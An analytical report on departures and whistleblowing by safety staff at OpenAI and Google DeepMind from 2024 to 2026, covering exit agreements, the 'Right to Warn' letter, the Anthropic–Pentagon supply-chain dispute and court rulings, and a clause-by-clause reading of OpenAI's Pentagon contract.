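In September 2024, William Saunders, who had resigned from OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that he had lost faith in the company to make responsible decisions about AGI by itself. He also testified that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass its access controls and steal its most advanced models. Unlike his judgement about AGI, this claim could be checked against OpenAI's security records, but they are private, so it rests on his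 testimony.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined as a governance researcher in 2022, left in April 2024 and was more forthcoming. He wrote that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. Like Saunders's loss of faith, his was partly a prediction about the company's future conduct.

Kokotajlo was more specific with the New York Times that June. He said Microsoft had tested a version of its Bing search engine containing an early form of GPT-4 in India, without the approval of a safety board that was supposed to review such releases. Microsoft at first denied this, then confirmed the test. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* also reported the denial. The New Yorker later reported that an employee had asked one of OpenAI's directors whether she knew about "the breach" in India, and that Altman had not mentioned it during many hours of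 briefings to the board. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at OpenAI at the time, said the missed review "was kind of completely ignored".

This is probably the most useful disclosure about self-regulation by any of the 2024 leavers. It concerns an actual deployment decision, and the company accused of skipping the review eventually admitted it. OpenAI had an internal safeguard, but its largest investor bypassed it, and the directors did not hear of this from their chief executive.

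### Leike and the missing computing power

Jan Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who led the Superalignment team together, both left in May 2024. In posts on X on 17 May, Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", the computing power needed to run experiments. He ended with an appeal to the remaining staff: "I believe you can 'ship' the cultural change that's needed" (Goldman, 2024). Less than two weeks later, he joined Anthropic.

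The remark about culture is a judgement by someone well placed to make it. The remark about compute is easier to check because OpenAI publicly committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the work when it announced the team in 2023.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports, citing six people familiar with the Superalignment team, that OpenAI never gave the team the promised share. The company's quarterly budgets allotted it far less than 20%. Researchers could request extra capacity between budgets, but the sources said senior managers routinely turned the team down. Their accounts of the timing differed. Five said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and then reinstated him under pressure from staff and investors. Sutskever had voted to fire him and never returned to work, so the team lost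 the one person with enough standing to argue for its share. Another source said the shortage dated from the team's first days.

One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team exactly what OpenAI had promised. The promise could have meant a fifth of the July 2023 computing power in each of the four years, 5% in each, or almost nothing until a large allocation in the last year. In August 2024 Altman described it as a commitment to safety work across the company, although OpenAI had announced it together with the new team and outsiders had generally assumed it was for that team.

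Four people who worked on or closely with the team later told the New Yorker that it had received between 1% and 2% of OpenAI's compute, and one researcher said that most of this was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. OpenAI disputes that it reserved the better hardware for work that made money. A share of 1% to 2% is less than a fifth, but the 5% reading is harder to rule out from these numbers alone, because 2% of OpenAI's compute would equal 5% of its July 2023 compute if the total had grown two and a half times since then. The article also reports that when Leike complained to Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If she said this, it hardly matters which definition of the commitment is right.

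Leike's claim has therefore held up well, though most of the evidence for it comes from unnamed sources. Kahn's sources asked for anonymity because they feared losing their jobs or shares.

OpenAI disbanded Superalignment within days of the two leaders' departures and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other teams. In a reply reported by Kahn, Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and said OpenAI had to do better on safety as its models grew more consequential. They emphasised testing models under development more than theories about how to make future ones safe. People disagree about whether closing the team was bad for safety. Holmes's *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* suggests there might be a case for placing safety researchers among the people who build the models, but grants that critics had good reason to be sceptical.

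Kokotajlo estimated in August 2024 that nearly half of the people who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left OpenAI within several months (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). This is one former employee's count, and he had to decide who belonged in the category. Still, it does not favour the optimistic view that safety researchers were simply moving to work more closely with engineers, because one would not then expect so many of them to leave.

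### How the exit agreements worked

Most former staff would not talk to journalists about what was happening at OpenAI. Vox explained why on the day of Leike's posts. Its reporter Kelsey Piper had seen the agreement that OpenAI gave departing staff.

The agreement included confidentiality and non-disparagement terms and a general release, in which the departing employee gave up legal claims against the company. Anyone who signed could not criticise OpenAI for the rest of their life. They also could not acknowledge that the agreement existed, according to the Vox passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*.

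In return for this silence, OpenAI only let departing employees keep shares that had already vested, which they had good reason to think were theirs. Its paperwork gave them 60 days to sign the release or lose those shares, but in two cases that Vox examined, the documents expired after seven days. When one of these employees asked for another week to review them, a company representative replied that OpenAI required the signature within seven days. A representative told someone else that refusing to sign "could impact your equity".

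One former employee refused to sign anyway and found a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his shares and told him instead that he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. Because OpenAI was a private company, its staff could not sell shares on a stock exchange and had to wait for these occasional sales, which the company arranged. An employee shut out of all of them might own shares worth millions of dollars on paper and never be able to sell any. OpenAI could truthfully say that it had never taken back anyone's vested shares while still making it very expensive to refuse.

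On 18 May, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back vested shares and never would. He also said that he had not known about the provision allowing this and was embarrassed by it. Four days later, Vox published a second story based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents, some supplied by former employees. Business Insider reported that Altman's signature was on incorporation papers dated 10 April 2023 that gave the company power over departing employees' shares. Gizmodo noted that other senior executives had also signed relevant documents. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

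Altman's signature shows that no junior lawyer added the terms without approval from the top. It does not prove that he lied, because a chief executive may sign a long legal document without reading every clause. Kwon had also signed a separation letter that plainly stated the 60-day condition, which makes it harder to believe that nobody senior understood it.

On 23 May, OpenAI reversed its position and wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed the exit papers. In a statement carried by NBC Los Angeles, it said it would remove non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers and was releasing former staff from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". That exception covers agreements in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee, and the public does not know who holds one. Bloomberg's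 *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described those released as a majority of past employees. OpenAI did not release anyone from the ordinary duty to keep its secrets. It also did not at first guarantee that critics could sell their shares, saying only that it expected former employees to remain eligible.

Kokotajlo had refused to sign before any of this happened. Time reported that the shares he stood to lose were worth about $2 million, and he said they made up about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI's reversal meant that he would probably keep them, but he could not have counted on that in April. Few people who resign from AI companies have taken a comparable financial risk for the right to speak, which makes it hard to doubt that he believed what he said.

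After Vox's story in May 2024, outsiders could no longer reasonably treat former employees' silence as evidence that OpenAI had no serious safety problems. Among those who had signed, someone who thought everything was fine and someone who was badly worried would both have said nothing. Friendly farewells were not much better evidence. When Sutskever left, he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial. According to the New Yorker, he had earlier gathered seventy pages of internal messages to show the board why Altman and Brockman should not be running the company. He may have changed his mind in between, since he said publicly that he regretted his part in Altman's firing. But readers could not have learned from his farewell message alone that he had ever opposed their leadership.

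### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI's reversal, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Their argument was that the companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems and have only weak obligations to tell governments, so employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. The law on whistleblowers does not help much, they wrote, because it focuses on illegal activity and many of the risks that worried them were not yet subject to any regulation. They asked companies to accept four principles:

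1. The company will not use or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay or shares.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise concerns in public, so long as they protect trade secrets.
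4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth request is by far the most demanding. The signatories accepted that staff should first use an anonymous process if an adequate one existed. Until then, they wanted employees to remain free to take their concerns to the public. A company could fairly object that this would leave each employee to decide when a danger justified publishing a secret, and that some would decide badly. The signatories answered, in effect, that companies could avoid most such disclosures by setting up the anonymous process described in the second request.

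Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. Of the seven who had left, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler signed by name, and two signed anonymously. The four who still worked there all signed anonymously. The other two signatories were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked at DeepMind and was the only current employee to sign by name. Three prominent AI scientists, Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

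OpenAI had conceded most of the first request before the letter appeared. For the rest, it pointed to an anonymous hotline and a new Safety and Security Committee that included Altman, The Decoder reported. A hotline run by the company falls well short of a route to regulators, and employees could find it awkward to take a complaint about the chief executive to a committee he sits on. Altman left the committee that September. Google declined to comment to the New York Times. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, where Nanda had once worked, acknowledged that Anthropic had also put non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. He said the company was removing them and would not enforce them against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns.

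Platformer thought the charges against OpenAI were rather thin, given how alarmed the signatories were. That was a reasonable complaint in June 2024, since the signatories gave few specifics about which system was dangerous or which test someone had skipped. But they were still under confidentiality duties, which cover such specifics. A warning may be vague because the writer has no evidence or because the writer cannot lawfully publish it, and readers usually cannot tell which. California and other jurisdictions have since passed laws that protect some disclosures of this kind.

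### Brundage and a second team

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for AGI, left on friendly terms in October 2024 after six years at the company. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he called working there his dream job and said most people offered a job at OpenAI should take it. He left because he wanted to be more independent and had already told executives and the board what gaps he saw. Another reason was the limits on what he could publish, which he said "have become too much", though he thought some limits were reasonable and had helped write OpenAI's own.

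Most coverage of his essay picked up one sentence, which said that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world is not ready either. He immediately added that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial, and that being unready now is different from being on course to be unready when it matters. Reporters who treated the sentence as an accusation missed this. Agreement between him and his employer may be more worrying than an accusation, because a company that agrees it is not ready has to explain why it is not going more slowly.

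Brundage confirmed in the essay that OpenAI was also disbanding his team, AGI Readiness. Obsolete's *End of an Era* presented the news as another sign that the old OpenAI was dead. Some of the team's projects went to a new Mission Alignment team, which OpenAI disbanded in February 2026. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AGI Readiness, resigned a few weeks after Brundage and told colleagues that with the team gone she could not see a place to continue her work. In May 2026 she testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The Mendocino Voice (2026) counted her among three witnesses that day who suggested that the company was not properly fulfilling its mission. Musk's lawyers had called her, but she spoke under oath and OpenAI's lawyers could cross-examine her.

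In the same week as Brundage's announcement, the New York Times published an interview with Suchir Balaji, a researcher at OpenAI for nearly four years. He had left that August (see also Fortune, 2024). He had come to think that OpenAI broke copyright law by training its models on other people's work, a claim that courts can decide, unlike a complaint about culture.

### Departures in 2025

Steven Adler left OpenAI in November 2024 after four years of working on safety there. He announced his departure in late January 2025, writing on X that he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development". He argued that no laboratory knows how to make very capable AI reliably do what people want, and that a company that wants to be careful may still rush because its rivals are cutting corners. He did not accuse OpenAI of breaking a rule. If he is right, appointing more conscientious managers at one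 company would not help much, and neither would moving to a competitor. In October 2025 he wrote about OpenAI specifically in an essay for the New York Times. The company was about to allow erotic content for adults and said it had reduced the mental-health risks to users. Adler, who had once led product safety there, asked it to publish evidence.

Nolan (2025) described "The OpenAI Files", in which two non-profit watchdogs collected legal documents, press reports and insiders' accounts of the company's leadership and safety culture. A collection made by critics leaves out people who were content, but it let outsiders compare claims in one place that had come out separately.

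The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025. His team studied the economic effects of AI and had once been part of Brundage's AGI Readiness group. According to a Wired report that December, he wrote in a parting message to colleagues that the team faced a growing tension between doing rigorous research and advocating for the company. Wired's other sources said OpenAI had become reluctant to publish findings about harm to jobs. Kwon replied in an internal memo that OpenAI should also build solutions to the problems it studied, because it was putting the technology into the world. OpenAI told Wired that it had widened its economic research.

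To test the sources' claim, outsiders would need to compare the studies the team completed with those OpenAI released, but they have a list of only the released studies. Cunningham did not publish his reasons for leaving, unlike Zoë Hitzig, another OpenAI researcher, who published hers a few months later. The public learned of his message because Wired obtained it about three months after he left.

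## OpenAI's Pentagon agreement and Caitlin Kalinowski's resignation, 2026

Military work played almost no part in resignations from OpenAI before 2026, partly because the company did little of it for most of that time. Until January 2024, its usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses. OpenAI then deleted those words but kept a narrower rule against using its models to develop weapons or harm people. That December, it announced a partnership with Anduril, an American defence company, to improve defences against drones. In summer 2025, it signed a two-year Pentagon contract, worth up to $200 million, to build prototypes. Google, xAI and Anthropic made similar agreements that year, as Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*.

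OpenAI stayed off classified networks longer than Anthropic because, by its own account, it did not think its safeguards were ready. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon set the terms on which OpenAI followed.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began discussing with Anthropic whether to add Claude to GenAI.mil, a military AI platform. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses".

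On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, made this demand general policy by instructing officials to put "any lawful use" terms into all of the department's contracts for AI services. Zvi's *A Tale of Three Contracts* called the phrase "highly unusual language".

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions. Its policy for the department already allowed military work, including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but Anthropic insisted on keeping limits on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, defended both limits in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes things possible that "existing law was not written to address". It objected to autonomous weapons on technical grounds, because it did not believe Claude was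 reliable enough for a task in which mistakes could be so grave. The technical objection might lapse as models improve, but the objection about surveillance would stand until the law changed.

Neither limit gave Anthropic much control, because it had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see directly how the Pentagon was using Claude. The Pentagon was fighting to remove the limits even though Anthropic could not have checked whether they were being followed.

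Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other suppliers that had never raised them. He threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it did not accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on 27 February. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic endangers national security and the second that it is essential to it.

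Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that military decisions belong to the department, not private companies, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk.

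### What the label does, and how the courts have ruled

A supply-chain risk is ordinarily a supplier whose products might let someone spy on or sabotage government systems. The designation allows the Pentagon to exclude those products from its own contracts and from other companies' work for it. Hegseth went further and barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. The Pentagon also cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude, but required the company to keep supplying it for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

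The Pentagon relied on two statutes, so on 9 March Anthropic went to two courts, one in California and one in Washington. The courts reached opposite results.

| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose interference counts as a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What prompted the designation, in the court's view | Anthropic's criticism of the government | Its refusal of a contract term |
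| Effect of the department's procedural errors | Not harmless | Harmless |
| Ruling | Against the government, 27 August 2026 | For the government, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's only justification was a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after two of the three actions it was meant to support. The memorandum relied on the claim, which the government later dropped, that Anthropic kept backdoor access to Claude once the Pentagon had installed it. Lin noted that right after the designation, the department was still pursuing a contract with Anthropic and told the company "we are very close here". She concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by seeking to make an example of a critic.

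Lin made permanent the temporary injunction she had issued against the government's measures in March, The National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) explained. Her order does not require the government to buy anything from Anthropic, CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reported. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

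The judges in Washington had been less sympathetic from the start. On 8 April they refused to suspend the designation while they considered it, because they were reluctant to manage the Pentagon's purchases during an active military conflict. In that order, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), they already identified Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the designation.

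In September the majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California conclusions but was applying a broader statute. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

The Washington ruling is the more worrying one for a developer that wants to set its own limits. The majority reasoned that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company never touches the model again, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). By that reasoning, the Pentagon may treat restrictions built into a model as a security risk, even if they are well meant. It might treat any other supplier whose models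 refuse some military requests the same way.

With both rulings in force, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own contracts but cannot enforce Hegseth's wider ban, and other federal agencies can still buy from Anthropic. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse thought the full court would probably grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

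### OpenAI's terms, clause by clause

OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. A day later, it defended the deal in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), claiming it had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified AI, including Anthropic's. The company listed three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. It published what it called the relevant contract language, which is noticeably weaker than the red lines, but not the whole contract.

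The published text begins by allowing the department to use the system "for all lawful purposes", the permission Hegseth had demanded. The department must comply with the law, which "lawful" already requires, and with "operational requirements", which seem to be its own needs. It must also follow established protocols for safety and oversight. These could matter, but the text does not identify them.

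The weapons clause bars the department from letting the system "independently direct" autonomous weapons only where human control is required by law, regulation or a policy the department writes itself. OpenAI's red line contains no such condition. Similarly, the clause on other high-stakes decisions covers only those that already need a human's approval under the same rules.

The contract then cites Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, and repeats its requirement for rigorous testing. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the department decides what is appropriate.

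The intelligence clauses also rest largely on existing law. Handling of private information must comply with the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches, and with several surveillance laws and directives that already bind the department. The contract forbids "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, so it presumably allows monitoring under some constraint. It also bars domestic law enforcement except where the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of the armed forces as police, and other laws permit it.

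Restating the law in a contract has a little value. If the department broke one of these laws while using OpenAI's models, it would also breach the contract, and OpenAI says it could then terminate the agreement. But the clauses give the company no right to object to a lawful use it finds abhorrent, a right Anthropic had tried to keep.

OpenAI also claims that the agreement protects it against changes in the rules, because the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today". The published language only partly supports this. It cites Directive 3000.09 by its date, 25 January 2023, but the weapons clause refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" with no date. The surveillance laws are cited with years, as in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, but those years are part of their names, and Congress has amended that act many times. An unpublished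 clause may fix the rules as they stood in February 2026. Without one, a court might well read the undated references as meaning whatever the law is at the time.

#### The amendment of 2 March

Three days after reaching the agreement, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a provision that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The addition also records the department's understanding that this rules out deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with personal data bought from commercial sources.

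This is the strongest limit in the published text, and its reference to bought data goes furthest beyond existing law. For years, American intelligence agencies have bought data about people's movements and browsing without a warrant, on the theory that anyone may buy what is for sale. A contract that only required the Pentagon to obey the law would probably have let it analyse such data with OpenAI's models.

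The amendment still has weak points. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" may not cover information about Americans that the department collects while watching someone else. The sentence also opens with "consistent with applicable laws", which a government lawyer could cite to narrow its scope. OpenAI added that the department had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement. That assurance does not appear in the quoted language, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is binding. The amendment did not change the weapons clause.

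#### Who checks

OpenAI's better argument is about enforcement. It says the department can reach its models only through the cloud, OpenAI runs its own safety software around them, and its engineers and safety researchers with security clearances stay "in the loop". The software includes classifiers, which are programs that flag or block forbidden requests. OpenAI contrasted this with other laboratories that had reduced their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies.

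Facts the California district court later recorded about Anthropic partly support that contrast. The version of Claude built for national security customers had a monitor that scored requests for risk, but the monitor could not intervene and Anthropic could not see the scores. If OpenAI's description of its arrangements is accurate, it accepted weaker promises than Anthropic had but was better able to see whether the department kept them.

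However, a classifier can assess only the input it receives, and a request to summarise one person's travel records looks much the same whether or not a judge has approved the investigation. The contract permits "all lawful purposes", and its quoted language does not mention the safety software or the cleared staff, so it is unclear what happens if OpenAI blocks a request that the Pentagon considers lawful. The September ruling against Anthropic gives the Pentagon a fairly strong position in such a dispute.

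OpenAI argued that deploying its models only in the cloud would keep them out of fully autonomous weapons, which it said need a model running on the device itself. The agreement does not allow that. The argument is reasonable for a drone that has to work without a connection, but less reassuring for a model in a data centre that selects targets and sends them over a network to weapons elsewhere.

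Much of the disagreement depends on whether existing law is adequate. OpenAI wrote that the Pentagon considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. Someone who trusts the law, and trusts the department to follow it, will see little harm in a contract that repeats the law. Anthropic argued that the law had fallen behind what AI can do. If so, a contract that repeats the law doesn't protect people from uses the law fails to cover. OpenAI implicitly accepted that its first version had left at least one such use unclear when it added the wording on commercially acquired data.

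### What Kalinowski said

Kalinowski resigned on 7 March, eight days after OpenAI reached the agreement. She wrote publicly that AI "has an important role in national security", but objected that OpenAI had not deliberated enough about surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization. In a further post she called this "a governance concern first and foremost" and said the announcement had been rushed. She also expressed "deep respect for Sam and the team".

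Kalinowski's complaint was about how a company should decide whether to allow uses such as surveillance and autonomous weapons, and it would apply even if every term in the contract were excellent. She did not claim that OpenAI had agreed to either use or that anyone had lied, though some reports of her resignation could give that impression.

The published text also gives some support to the substance of Kalinowski's objections. The two lines she named are where the contract was weakest on the day OpenAI announced it. The original language did not clearly exclude buying commercial data about Americans, which is surveillance without judicial oversight. The weapons clause requires human control only where another rule already requires it.

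Headlines that called Kalinowski OpenAI's hardware chief overstated her role, which matters when judging how much she knew about the agreement. NPR gave her title as member of technical staff, a general title that OpenAI uses for many of its researchers and engineers. Nothing in her public account indicates that she took part in the negotiations with the Pentagon, and a robotics manager normally would not. She may have known how little senior staff discussed the agreement, or only that nobody had discussed it with her.

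OpenAI told NPR that the agreement created "a workable path for responsible national security uses of AI" and that it would keep talking to employees, government and civil society. In the same reply, OpenAI said "no autonomous weapons" without qualification, which is a broader commitment than the one in the contract language.

### Did her resignation change the agreement?

OpenAI's published amendment is dated 2 March, and Kalinowski announced her resignation on 7 March, so her departure cannot have caused it. Altman had also conceded the main point about haste on 2 March, when he wrote that OpenAI should not have rushed to announce the deal on the Friday and that it had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI's page on the agreement lists no later amendment, so there is no public sign that the contract changed after she left.

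Kalinowski or her colleagues might have pressed for the change internally before 2 March. That would be a case of voice working before exit, but nobody has published evidence of it. OpenAI was under pressure that weekend, including from customers and its own staff, and it had a commercial reason to look more careful than its critics claimed.

Kalinowski's complaint about insufficient deliberation is also much easier to believe because OpenAI amended the contract three days after reaching it and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that he rushed the announcement. His admission is better evidence than her resignation, because he had no motive to exaggerate OpenAI's haste. But he was talking mainly about the announcement, and a company can rush an announcement even after its lawyers have studied the agreement for months. OpenAI says it had been working hard on safeguards for classified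 use beforehand.

Kalinowski resigned after the amendment. She may have found it inadequate because it addressed only one of her two concerns, or she may have seen the hasty fix as further proof of a bad process. Her posts fit both explanations. She wrote that she planned to take some time off and then continue working on "responsible physical AI".

Other employees objected without leaving. On 13 March, a group from OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington court, according to the docket published by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. OpenAI had said publicly that the government should not designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so its management and dissenting staff agreed on that question. Google signed its own classified agreement that spring.

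### The refusal-rate documents

In September 2026 Biddle published contract documents that The Intercept had obtained by suing under the US Freedom of Information Act. One of them, labelled "P00003", was an expanded version of OpenAI's 2025 prototype contract. It included a request for a custom model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that would rarely decline to do what users ask. A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February, indicated that OpenAI had accepted P00003 that day.

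OpenAI and the Pentagon both denied ever agreeing to the phrase. OpenAI's spokesman said The Intercept appeared to have an earlier draft, and that OpenAI had rejected the language and the final contract did not include it. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the version with the phrase was the signed one. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the reporters to disregard that confirmation because the department needed more time to investigate.

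The documents are fairly good evidence that the Pentagon wanted a model that seldom refused, since OpenAI itself says the department proposed the language. They don't show whether OpenAI agreed to it. A lawyer could have picked up the wrong file, and both parties give the same account of the contract, but both have reasons to prefer that account. The full executed contract would settle the question, and the department could release the relevant clause without revealing anything about military operations.

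Government users can have good reasons to want fewer refusals. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Military users could reasonably want the same for questions about explosives or nerve agents. But a model trained to refuse very little might also refuse less often when someone asked for help with a use that OpenAI had ruled out. A signed promise of minimal refusals would also be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement in February that it remained unwilling to remove "key technical safeguards" to improve performance on national security work.

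The documents' implications for Kalinowski's complaint depend on whose account is correct. If OpenAI is telling the truth, its negotiators read at least one draft closely in early February and removed a troubling clause, which counts slightly against the idea that nobody deliberated. If the government lawyer's first answer was correct, OpenAI had accepted a term in tension with its public position three weeks before it announced the classified agreement, and Kalinowski's concern about undefined guardrails looks better founded than she could show at the time. Either way, the documents do not show how OpenAI's executives discussed surveillance or autonomous weapons, the two subjects she raised.

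### A former Army secretary joins OpenAI

On 2 November 2026 OpenAI announced that Dan Driscoll, a former secretary of the Army, would take a new post as its senior counselor for national security modernization. He will work with American allies, help OpenAI's staff understand what military and security institutions need, and advise on how AI can strengthen national security and cyber defence.

Driscoll had left the Pentagon only in September, after months of tension with Hegseth over the direction of the Army and the removal of senior officers, according to Vipers in *OpenAI hires former army secretary Dan Driscoll to cybersecurity role*. That tension makes it harder to present the appointment as simply a favour to Hegseth, who imposed the "any lawful use" terms, but it still raises the usual worry about officials who join companies that sell to their old departments. Rogelberg (2026), in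 *OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, reported that Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, saw a possible conflict of interest and described the hire as part of a trend at OpenAI towards defence projects.

Driscoll was running the Army when OpenAI made its classified agreement, but no public evidence connects him to it. His appointment is good evidence that OpenAI wants more national security business, which Kalinowski had never opposed in principle. It matters more to her complaint whether OpenAI also gave someone the authority to delay the next agreement until its limits were settled. Driscoll's published duties include advising on "responsible use" with allies, but they do not include that authority.

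## Google's classified AI agreement and the resignations that followed, 2026

In late April 2026, two months after OpenAI made its own deal, Google agreed to supply its Gemini models for the Pentagon's classified networks. Some Google staff had spent those two months trying to prevent the deal, and outsiders know much more about their attempt than about any similar effort at OpenAI. Most of the detail comes from Alex Turner, a safety researcher who left Google DeepMind on 9 June over the agreement and described his campaign five weeks later in *Why I left Google DeepMind*.

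Turner does not quote private conversations without permission, and he warns readers to weigh his descriptions of those conversations knowing they cannot verify them. Neither Demis Hassabis nor Jeff Dean, the two executives he tried hardest to persuade, appears to have publicly described their exchanges with him. But parts of the campaign were public or reached the press, so his account does not rest entirely on his word.

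### The campaign inside Google

Turner first objected to Google's sale of cloud services to American immigration agencies, after federal officers killed two people in January. Google had already ignored a large petition about this, and he doubted that sit-ins or strikes would do any better, so he looked for one person whose departure would badly damage the company. He settled on Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of Gemini, who had publicly condemned one of the killings. Dean suggested that he write to Hassabis, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai, and the head of Google Cloud, Thomas Kurian. None of the three replied, but Dean agreed to have lunch with Turner in March.

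Before that lunch, the Pentagon gave Anthropic its ultimatum, and Turner began trying to stop Google from accepting "any lawful use" terms. On 26 February he posted a call to stand with Anthropic in a DeepMind discussion channel, and more than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart. He noted their names and approached them privately about a petition to Dean. About 250 people at DeepMind and Google's research division signed within a day or two. They asked Dean to do everything in his power to stop any deal that crossed basic red lines on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

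The New York Times obtained the petition, so Turner's account is not the only evidence that it existed. According to the newspaper, a footnote said that many signatories opposed warrantless surveillance of anyone in the world but had left this out of their request to improve their chances. Turner now regrets asking for protection only for Americans, because he thinks the signatories gave up part of what they wanted before negotiations started.

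Turner also looked for help outside Google. In 2018 almost 300 academics had publicly backed the employees who opposed Project Maven. On 25 February 2026 Turner attended a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI in Paris. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has campaigned against autonomous weapons for a decade, chairs the association's steering committee. In remarks that Turner recorded, Russell said from the stage that the association would probably poll its members on a statement supporting Anthropic, if there was time. Turner writes that the association never held the poll or issued a statement, and that its interim director gave him a changing list of reasons.

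The campaign's clearest public success came in March, when Anthropic sued the government and AI professionals at competing companies filed a brief telling the court that Anthropic's concerns were legitimate. The non-profit Protect Democracy organised the brief. Eighteen people from DeepMind signed it, eight of them through Turner's efforts, and so did Dean. Turner also urged Google's lawyers to file a brief for the company itself. Microsoft filed one, but Google did not.

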